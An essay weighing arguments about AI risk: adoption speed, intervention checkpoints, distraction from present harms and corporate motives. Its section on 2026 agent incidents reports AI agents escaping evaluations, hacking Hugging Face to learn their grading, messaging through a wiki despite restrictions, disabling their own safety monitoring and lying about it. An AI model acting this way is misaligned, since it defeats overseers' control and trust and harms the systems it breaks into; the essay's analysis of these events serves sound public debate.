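These figures count anyone who uses AI, however little. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

By late 2026 each side had figures in its favour. On the side of slow adoption, AI was helping with only about 6% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found call centre employment just 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, although answering customers is one of the most obvious jobs for a chatbot. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes the adoption of generative AI as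 normal to the point of being boring.

Adoption has been much faster inside the AI companies. According to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated that month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

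The AI Futures Project had predicted this difference. Its case for rapid change relies on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies face few regulators and know the tools well. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly excluded military AI from their analysis. The slow spread of AI through call centres is therefore good evidence about jobs, but weak evidence about the events that worry the AI Futures Project, which would begin at a few AI companies in California.

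### Whether AI will run into speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the world limits how fast AI can learn. They say some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials, and societies will not let AI systems run these at will. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so two decades can't be the minimum time needed to learn. It attributes the limit to how much data present systems need, which could change.

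LeCun cites the same teenagers as evidence of how far machines have to go. Both uses are fair, since a large gap between machines and people shows that current methods are poor and that better ones are possible. But a commenter on the reply, who has taught people to ride motorcycles, objected that learners steer correctly without being told how, perhaps because evolution has already given them most of what they need. If so, people are not simply better at learning from small amounts of data, and AI may have further to go than the comparison suggests.

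Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI development to increase gradually, with no single moment of take-off. The AI Futures Project also expects no sudden jump, but points out that a continuous curve can be very steep, like the face of Mount Everest. Gradual progress could therefore still leave little time to react.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more sharply with the AI Futures Project about superintelligence, a concept they think is incoherent as people usually understand it. They argue that intelligence has no single scale and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. The AI Futures Project replies that size has no single scale either, since a snake can be longer than a person but thinner, yet everyone can see that a jumbo jet is bigger than both.

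Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance sets a limit that people have nearly reached. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. The gap had been about 20 points in the spring of 2025 and was already small by the spring of 2026. Strictly, the prediction still stands, since we would expect two ties in a row if the limit were at the human level, but we might also see them if AI systems were still improving and about to surpass people.

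### Danger without wide adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor originally wrote that they saw both the benefits and the risks of AI as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". If they were right, slow adoption would delay the risks as well as the benefits.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan limited this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They wrote that slow adoption supports their view of jobs but not their view of misuse, because an attacker, such as a thief breaking into a bank, can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. On misuse, they argue instead that society can strengthen its defences faster than attackers can exploit new abilities. They admit that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for such defences.

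Kapoor and Narayanan made their larger concession after AI agents broke out of test environments that summer. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that their original essay paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models. They also say they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They maintain the rest of their framework.

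The importance of this concession depends partly on whether a company can build AGI without leaving the laboratory, a question that Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises about the original essay. If AI must learn law by practising in real courts, and medicine on real wards, then slow adoption also slows its progress, and no company's AI can get far ahead of what the public has seen. If AI can learn enough from mathematics, programming and simulated tasks, a company might have a dangerous system before it has sold anything. The best results of 2026 were in subjects where a computer can check the answer, which suggests that laboratories can make much of the progress towards AGI on their own. They have not yet reached it, since models still do badly at choosing what research to pursue.

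### How much evidence to wait for

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They do not call nuclear war speculative, because nobody can settle its risk in the same way. They also think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

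The AI Futures Project doubts that the distinction works, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. The group also thinks the distinction would be a poor reason to wait even if it did work, and gives the coronavirus as an example. In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a debate between people who extrapolated the growth in cases and people who relied on how rarely such disasters happen. The second camp thought that predicting a pandemic required too many unproven assumptions.

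One pandemic doesn't show that every alarm deserves action, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. The asteroid is a more telling case because it was a speculative risk by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, and astronomers responded by measuring it at once. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not object, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading goal. If so, calling a danger speculative can justify choosing research over restrictions, but not ignoring the danger.

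The last of the AI Futures Project's six points is about dangers that are decades away. It lists problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled, including antibiotic resistance and the American national debt. Warnings about both were public for decades, so they are also examples of people seeing a problem coming and failing to act.

### The argument from checkpoints

Some sceptics think that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, even a superintelligent one. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Put briefly, it runs:

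1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy and to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, as well as their chance to switch it off.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well.

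Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent and all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" is "straightforward: don't build one." Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that an AI system would want to preserve people because it would depend on them for power and chips, making them "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours." Only a fully automated economy would end that dependence, and people could stop long before building one. Eric Schmidt of Google asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested they would turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, though he worried more about malicious people than about superintelligence.

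Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence from the later ones, in which they have little faith. This is because a superintelligence would be far better than people at planning, persuading and hacking, so it could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. Even simple programs can be hard to remove. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the computer scientist Tom Dietterich said he believed that some old computer viruses are still on the internet.

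Several safeguards protect little better than one if they all fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five checkpoints stops the danger four times out of five, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is then 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 3,125. But if a superintelligence can defeat the last four, only the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build it, gives any protection, and the chance of failure is 1 in 5.

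Swoboda and colleagues argue less convincingly when they move from what a superintelligence is to what it would achieve. Their definition of superintelligence almost guarantees that it would win, and does not cover AI that is somewhat better than people at some things and worse at others. Such systems will probably come first, and checkpoints may work well against them. Richards and colleagues also reasonably point out that money alone does not run power stations and chip factories, though an AI system might still persuade or pay people to run them.

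The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. Swoboda and colleagues consider it the most promising, but say it works only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to. New abilities often surprise developers, who understand little of how their models work. Companies also have commercial reasons to play down the danger, and none of the leading ones joined the pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. Pinker's advice against building a Doomsday Computer works only if engineers can recognise one, and they are more likely to build one that they believe is safe.

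Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that people *can* prevent the catastrophe, not that they will or that they can do so without preparing. For example, a border checkpoint works only if it has guards who know what to look for.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, systems far short of superintelligence put several of these checkpoints to something like a test. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan describe other cases that soon came to light, in which agents used an old wiki to exchange messages despite restrictions and attacked a software library to try to upload malicious code.

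Models from companies other than OpenAI have also broken into real systems. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had done so during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic (2026) found in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

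Outsiders learned of some of these events much sooner than others. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in the month it happened, but evidence that the agents had communicated and cooperated beforehand emerged only in August, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) reports that OpenAI had apparently known of one major incident for months before it became public. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month.

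Most of the 19 cases happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but the warnings that might have prompted OpenAI to tighten its controls in June did not reach the public until the autumn. That three-month delay is nearly as long as AI's time horizon now takes to double.

Commentators interpret the incidents differently. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks they make it more likely that people would lose a conflict with machines. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) is most disturbed by how the agents communicated and by a kind of selflessness in their teamwork. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026) reports the events alongside a warning from Russell. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) thinks the panic was overdone, because OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents and they simply followed a logical route to an outside server. None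 of these cases seems severe enough to count as loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term.

But Higgins's explanation does not help someone who relies on checkpoints. If agents escaped because a leading company neglected ordinary precautions, then the people at the checkpoint were not doing their job, even though these systems were much easier to contain than a superintelligence would be.

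Kapoor and Narayanan draw a more hopeful lesson. They had predicted that dangerous behaviour would appear gradually, and they point out that these agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The events of 2026 bore out their prediction and contradicted the expectation that the first sign of trouble would be a catastrophe.

However, a list of discovered incidents can't show that warnings always come first, because it would omit any agents that successfully hid their actions. ABC News reported in October, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI caught these cases too, but the agents had interfered with the monitoring that early warning depends on.

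The two camps also disagree about the remedy. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to invest mainly in control, which means restricting and monitoring agents whatever their aims. They say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, though better agents will require better methods. The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that control is valuable while AI is near the human level but won't contain a superintelligence. It compared relying on control to using ordinary web encryption against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, when it would be wiser not to have Mossad as an enemy. The incidents support Kapoor and Narayanan's view of present systems but cannot settle who is right about much stronger ones.

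Warnings have produced lasting change before. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, infected some 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, recalls that computer scientists responded by setting up a dedicated emergency response team. Public alarm about AI has been shorter-lived. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety concerns have taken over the debate at least once a year since 2023.

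The response went further in 2026 than in earlier years. Members of Congress demanded action, and Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help pace progress. In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were giving outside evaluators much closer access to their work. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including these two, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

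That deadline fell five months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and the White House accord behind it is voluntary. European law has more force, since the European Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose models and restrict their sale. But some lawyers read the law's research exemption as covering tests of unreleased models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). If they are right, the law would not apply to the kind of testing in which these agents got out.

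## Whether warnings about future AI draw attention from present harms

People who think advanced AI is far off often also argue that focusing on hypothetical machines takes effort away from helping the people whom AI systems already harm through biased decisions, fraud and surveillance. The distance objection alone implies only that people lose nothing important by leaving AGI until later. If these critics are right, starting early also does damage, because present harms go unaddressed in the meantime.

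### What the critics say

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, responded with Emily Bender and two other co-authors of "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote, "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the rapid spread of synthetic media.

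That June an editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

Critics raised the complaint again in September 2026, during the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Bode called the press's obsession with doomsday a "misdirection" and noticed that words like "corruption" and "deregulation" were missing from the coverage. Lennard found the timing suspicious, because the executives' warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Some critics think companies distract the public on purpose. But Lennard points out that talk of extinction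 is a convenient way to avoid known harms whatever the executives believe, so critics can look for signs of distraction without establishing anyone's motives.

The critics object more to what they regard as fantasy than to concern about the future. Gebru and colleagues call the "powerful digital minds" of the pause letter imaginary. Bode sees no evidence that software is about to wake up and kill everyone, but he accepts that somebody could use AI to develop a bioweapon or take down a power grid, and he considers these serious threats.

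Every cause takes attention from some other cause. A cancer charity takes donations that might have gone to heart disease, but people don't usually call it a distraction unless they doubt that cancer exists. Bengio writes that people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe for fear that it will use up all the public's attention. He says he would understand the request if they had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible. *Nature and the machines* makes a related point, accusing the journal *Nature* of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. If *Nature* is wrong, everyone could die, whereas if the worried side is wrong, some victims of bias or fraud wait longer for help, which is also a real harm.

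The complaint that warnings about future AI distract from present harms does not show that the danger is small. The complaint may still be true, though, and people who take the danger seriously have reason to know how much attention the warnings take away from those harms.

### The argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim legislation at future AI.
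2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts people from the harms AI does today.

For each alleged effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. The table gives their answers.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Do warnings cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
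| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry | Not shown. Money could go to both kinds of problem |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly. Academics, politicians and civil society also take part | Unlikely. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates too, usually by playing risks down | It could, if they win self-regulation |
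| Companies talk about future risks | Limited evidence. Google publicly apologised for biased images and withdrew the tool | Doubtful. OpenAI's whistleblowers alleged that it tried to silence talk of risk | Somewhat, if the talk is abstract and belittles present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not. California passed laws against deepfakes | No. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | It could in principle |

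Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims behind the argument are largely unsupported. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Gebru and colleagues were attacking. Readers can still judge Swoboda and colleagues' reasoning for themselves, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

The answers about companies are now the weakest, because they rest on events of 2024, when one could still doubt that executives said much about future risks. In September 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown and spoke of a threat to humanity's existence. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru says such leaders are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. The White House accord of autumn 2026 is voluntary, which is consistent with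 Gebru's account.

Swoboda and colleagues also argue that investment and talk of extinction rose together because ChatGPT caused both, but they don't apply the same explanation to interest in AI ethics. They cite steady or growing interest in AI ethics as evidence that warnings about extinction do not draw attention away from it. But ChatGPT probably raised that interest too, and it might have grown even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. A rise in attention to present harms shows that the warnings did not stop it from growing, but does not rule out that they slowed its growth.

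They doubt the second premise more, because executives could dominate a debate about present harms just as easily as one about extinction, and a law passed out of fear of future systems might also restrain present ones. They concede that there may be some distraction and that the two kinds of risk sometimes call for different measures.

### Three experiments on public concern

The simplest version of the complaint is that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or fraud. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people recruited online in 2024. The first experiment involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, and nobody took part in more than one.

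One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for every group that read them. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

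Headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

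In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if no effect were real, so they corrected for the number of tests. The drop's adjusted *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. People who think the warnings distract can fairly cite this drop, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. It found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

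Hoes does not seem to have wanted this result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes her post announcing it, which contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom", and says that if she was biased, it was against finding it.

Five headlines read in one sitting, however, are little exposure compared with years of news. Ratings also don't force people to choose between dangers, since a person can give nine out of ten to every danger on a list. But newspapers have limited space, so if stories about extinction replace stories about a faulty benefits system, readers may never hear about the benefits system. Bode's complaint is about such omissions, which an experiment that hands people their headlines cannot detect.

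Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that public concern about present harms is resilient. The opposition to data centres and classroom AI that Lennard describes arose during more than three years of prominent warnings about extinction. Campaigners even worry that extinction fails to hold people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that the public becomes more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, so they have practical reasons to find out which messages work.

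### Money, staff and legislative time

When the University of Zurich announced the experiments, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, explains that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but provide little evidence about which problems institutions choose to fund, staff and regulate. A voter can worry about both kinds of problem at once, but the time a civil servant spends on one is not available for the other.

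Even so, the total can grow. Suppose a legislative committee holds 20 days of hearings on AI each year, all about present harms. Alarm about extinction leads it to hold 24 days, of which 6 are about extinction. Present harms now get 18 days and have lost 2. If the alarm had led to 30 days of hearings, with the same 6 about extinction, present harms would have gained 4. In general, if a share *s* of the new total goes to future risks, present harms lose out unless the total grows by at least

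*s* / (1 − *s*).

If future risks take a quarter of hearing time, total hearing time must grow by a third for present harms to get as much as before. Only growth caused by the warnings should count, and that is hard to measure because ChatGPT would have led to more hearings anyway.

Warnings about future AI do not seem to have crowded present harms out of early government action. President Biden's executive order on AI came in October 2023, five months after hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, had warned that month that talk of existential harm diverts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on deepfakes in 2024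 but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked smaller models that might do as much damage. A year later he signed one law on catastrophic risks from the largest models and another on companion chatbots.

The critics have better evidence from Britain. At the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered matters such as democracy and civil rights. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That is reasonable for a two-day meeting, but in February 2025 the government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Although the government's stated reason was national security,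 not extinction, an institute with some of its best AI specialists had chosen severe risks over bias, the kind of choice Buolamwini feared.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The committee also said that catastrophe could not be ruled out and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

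There is little sign that warnings about future AI reduced funding for work on present harms, at least at first. The Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That same month it gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its previous grant of $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without giving a deadline.

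Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so the grants made in August 2023 may reflect opinions from before the alarm. They do at least rule out a sudden collapse in funding. The source of the money matters too. Much of the funding for work on existential risk has come from Open Philanthropy, which also paid for work on pandemics and malaria. If it had never taken up AI, it might well have spent the money on mosquito nets rather than on studies of algorithmic bias.

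### Where the two agendas meet and where they compete

Gebru and colleagues agreed with parts of the letter they attacked, including its call for watermarks and provenance records, which help people tell real media from synthetic. They also want companies to answer for what their products do. A liability law to that effect could cover both a hiring program that rejects women and an agent that breaks into a government database. The agent break-ins of 2026 are hard to assign to either agenda, because they were present harms of a kind that people worried about future AI had predicted.

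Bengio thinks that the two camps should be allies because both want public oversight of AI, and that their infighting makes oversight less likely. President Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 supports him, because it ended the order's provisions on discrimination as well as those on the most powerful models.

Work on present harms may also reduce existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. Forged recordings, for instance, might lead a government to misjudge an enemy during a nuclear crisis. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*TIME*, 2023), Brauner and Chan likewise argue that tackling current problems could help prevent extinction. But someone who works on present harms only for this reason will rank them by how much they add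 to the chance of catastrophe, and would put a biased hiring program near the bottom, however much it hurts the people it rejects.

Some measures address only present harms or only future risks. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Conversely, a law that applies only to models above some capability threshold does not cover a simple program that wrongly denies someone a loan.

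The two sides can disagree about openness. Gebru and colleagues would require companies to disclose their training data and the architecture of their models, which would help outsiders trace a bias to its source. Bengio wants companies to reveal what their models can do, but not necessarily the key ingredients, and he worries about what people might do with freely available code once models are powerful enough. A legislature writing disclosure rules for advanced models would have to choose between these positions.

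## The charge that warnings are meant to hold back competitors

Many of the people who warn most loudly about advanced AI also sell it, and their critics suspect they do so for commercial reasons. This suspicion, the first premise of the motive objection, covers several accusations, and evidence for one can count against another. For instance, a company that hopes to impress investors with its product's power does not obviously want a law that could keep the product off the market.

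### Four alleged purposes

A worried executive and a cynical one can give the same warning, but we would expect them to behave differently. The table compares the behavior we would expect under each alleged purpose with the behavior we would expect if the concern were sincere.

| Alleged purpose | What it predicts | What sincere concern predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying rivals | The speaker wants limits on others, keeps building, and loses interest after catching up | The speaker accepts the same limits, even at a cost |
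| Regulatory capture | The company backs rules that small firms and open models cannot meet, and fights rules that would constrain its own products | The company backs strict rules for the most capable models, including its own |
| Advertising | Warnings dwell on the product's power, come when the company needs investors, and omit embarrassing failures | Warnings follow alarming events and include the company's own failures |
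| Raising money for safety research | Warnings come mainly from people who depend on donations | People with nothing to raise money for also give warnings, and some lose money by it |

Almost any company that calls for a slowdown can be accused of trying to delay its rivals. A pause gives a company that is behind time to catch up, and a company that is ahead keeps its lead if everyone slows down together. Having something to gain from a slowdown is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. A company shows good faith much more convincingly by accepting a slowdown that requires some sacrifice.

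People can also support the same rule for different reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both benefited from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists wanted people to drink less, and the bootleggers wanted the legal shops closed. In a June 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, comparing sincere campaigners to the Baptists and company heads who want protection from competition to the bootleggers. If Andreessen is right, proving that the campaigners are honest doesn't rule out that the companies want to hold back competitors.

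### Elon Musk and the pause letter

Musk was the most famous person to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 22, 2023, which called for a pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Nevada's company records show that he had incorporated X.AI on March 9. In April reporters learned that he had bought thousands of the chips used to train AI, and in July he announced the company, xAI, as a competitor to OpenAI.

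Musk's call for a pause in AI development is the best example for anyone who thinks warnings are meant to delay rivals. His company had no model close to GPT-4, so the pause would have restrained OpenAI while hardly affecting his own work, and he went on developing AI.

But Musk's conduct is consistent with both believing in the danger and wanting to win. He had been giving similar warnings since at least 2014, when he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" and had no AI company of his own. He later said he had known that the call for a pause was futile and had wanted to be on record as recommending one. If that is true, he wasn't counting on the letter to hold OpenAI back, though we have only his word for it. He endorsed slower progress again in September 2026, after he had caught up.

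Musk's interests also reveal little about the other signatories. Bengio and Russell signed the letter too, and neither had a rival model to protect.

### Andrew Ng and licences for AI

In October 2023, Ng accused large companies of using fear of extinction against open-source AI. He was objecting to the licensing of AI models, which Sam Altman had recommended to a Senate committee that May. Altman had said a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that fear of extinction and burdensome licensing were both bad ideas, and that together they made a "colossally dumb" policy.

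Licensing could harm open models even if nobody intended it to. After releasing a model for anyone to download, a developer can't recall it or switch off the copies, so a licence that required a working off switch would amount to a ban on open models. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues more broadly that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that leave AI less transparent and in fewer hands. That may be a good reason to oppose such decisions, but the argument concerns their effects, not anyone's motives.

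OpenAI's conduct does not fit a lasting plan to shut out competitors with licences. At the same hearing, Altman asked the senators not to hold back small companies and open models. In June 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful models.

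Sincere concern does not explain this change well either, because models had become far more capable in those two years. Licensing had some support in Washington in 2023 and very little after Trump returned to office, and Altman's position changed accordingly. This suggests that he adjusts his requests to what politicians want to hear, which is a reason to distrust him but isn't the conspiracy Ng described.

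### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay admitting that he was deeply afraid of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

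California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed the month before, is the obvious law to test this charge against. It requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

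A rule is most likely to ruin small firms when complying costs every firm about the same amount. Suppose it costs $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but half for a startup that takes in $10 million. If companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt, the startup pays nothing, and the smallest company that has to comply pays 1% of its revenue. Sacks could reply that other states may pass laws with no such exemption, and that a startup would struggle to keep track of fifty different sets of rules. That is a fair worry about state laws in general, but SB 53 itself is poorly suited to holding back startups.

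SB 53 might be a better weapon against large rivals. Anthropic already published the kind of document the law requires, so the law gave it less new work than it gave companies that had neglected safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes this accusation about Amodei's proposals generally, arguing that they would have the government impose Anthropic's existing practices on everyone. But this is weak evidence of motive, because a sincere company would also adopt the practices it believed in and then ask for a law requiring them.

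### Coxon, Amodei and the sale of shares

The September 2026 alarm began with Jacob Coxon, who had given up money to raise it. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If he had only wanted publicity, he could have waited until November and received the shares as well.

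Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and might gain if his warning made all AI companies look more valuable. But he had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and the slowdown he wanted could easily lower the shares' value. Karpf's *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) predicted that Coxon would have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. Such a job would reduce his loss, but it seems a strange reason to leave a company that was about to make its staff rich.

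Anthropic's reaction is also hard to describe as advertising. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A company trying to impress investors would not normally let a senior scientist say this in public.

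Amodei's position is more open to suspicion. He called for slower progress on September 12, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26. The November sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The article says they used Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed capital.

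Amodei gives two other reasons for the timing. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Both happened, and both would alarm a sincere person, but the preparations for the sale took place in the same months, so the date of the essay fits either explanation. OpenAI is a partial comparison. Altman joined in the warnings while saying that it would be "ill-advised" for his company to go public at that point, so at least one company that raised the alarm was not about to sell shares.

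### Scott Alexander's reply

In an October 2026 essay, Alexander calls every version of the corporate plot "clearly false" and gives three reasons: independent experts are just as concerned as the companies, company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the plots would be "incredibly dumb".

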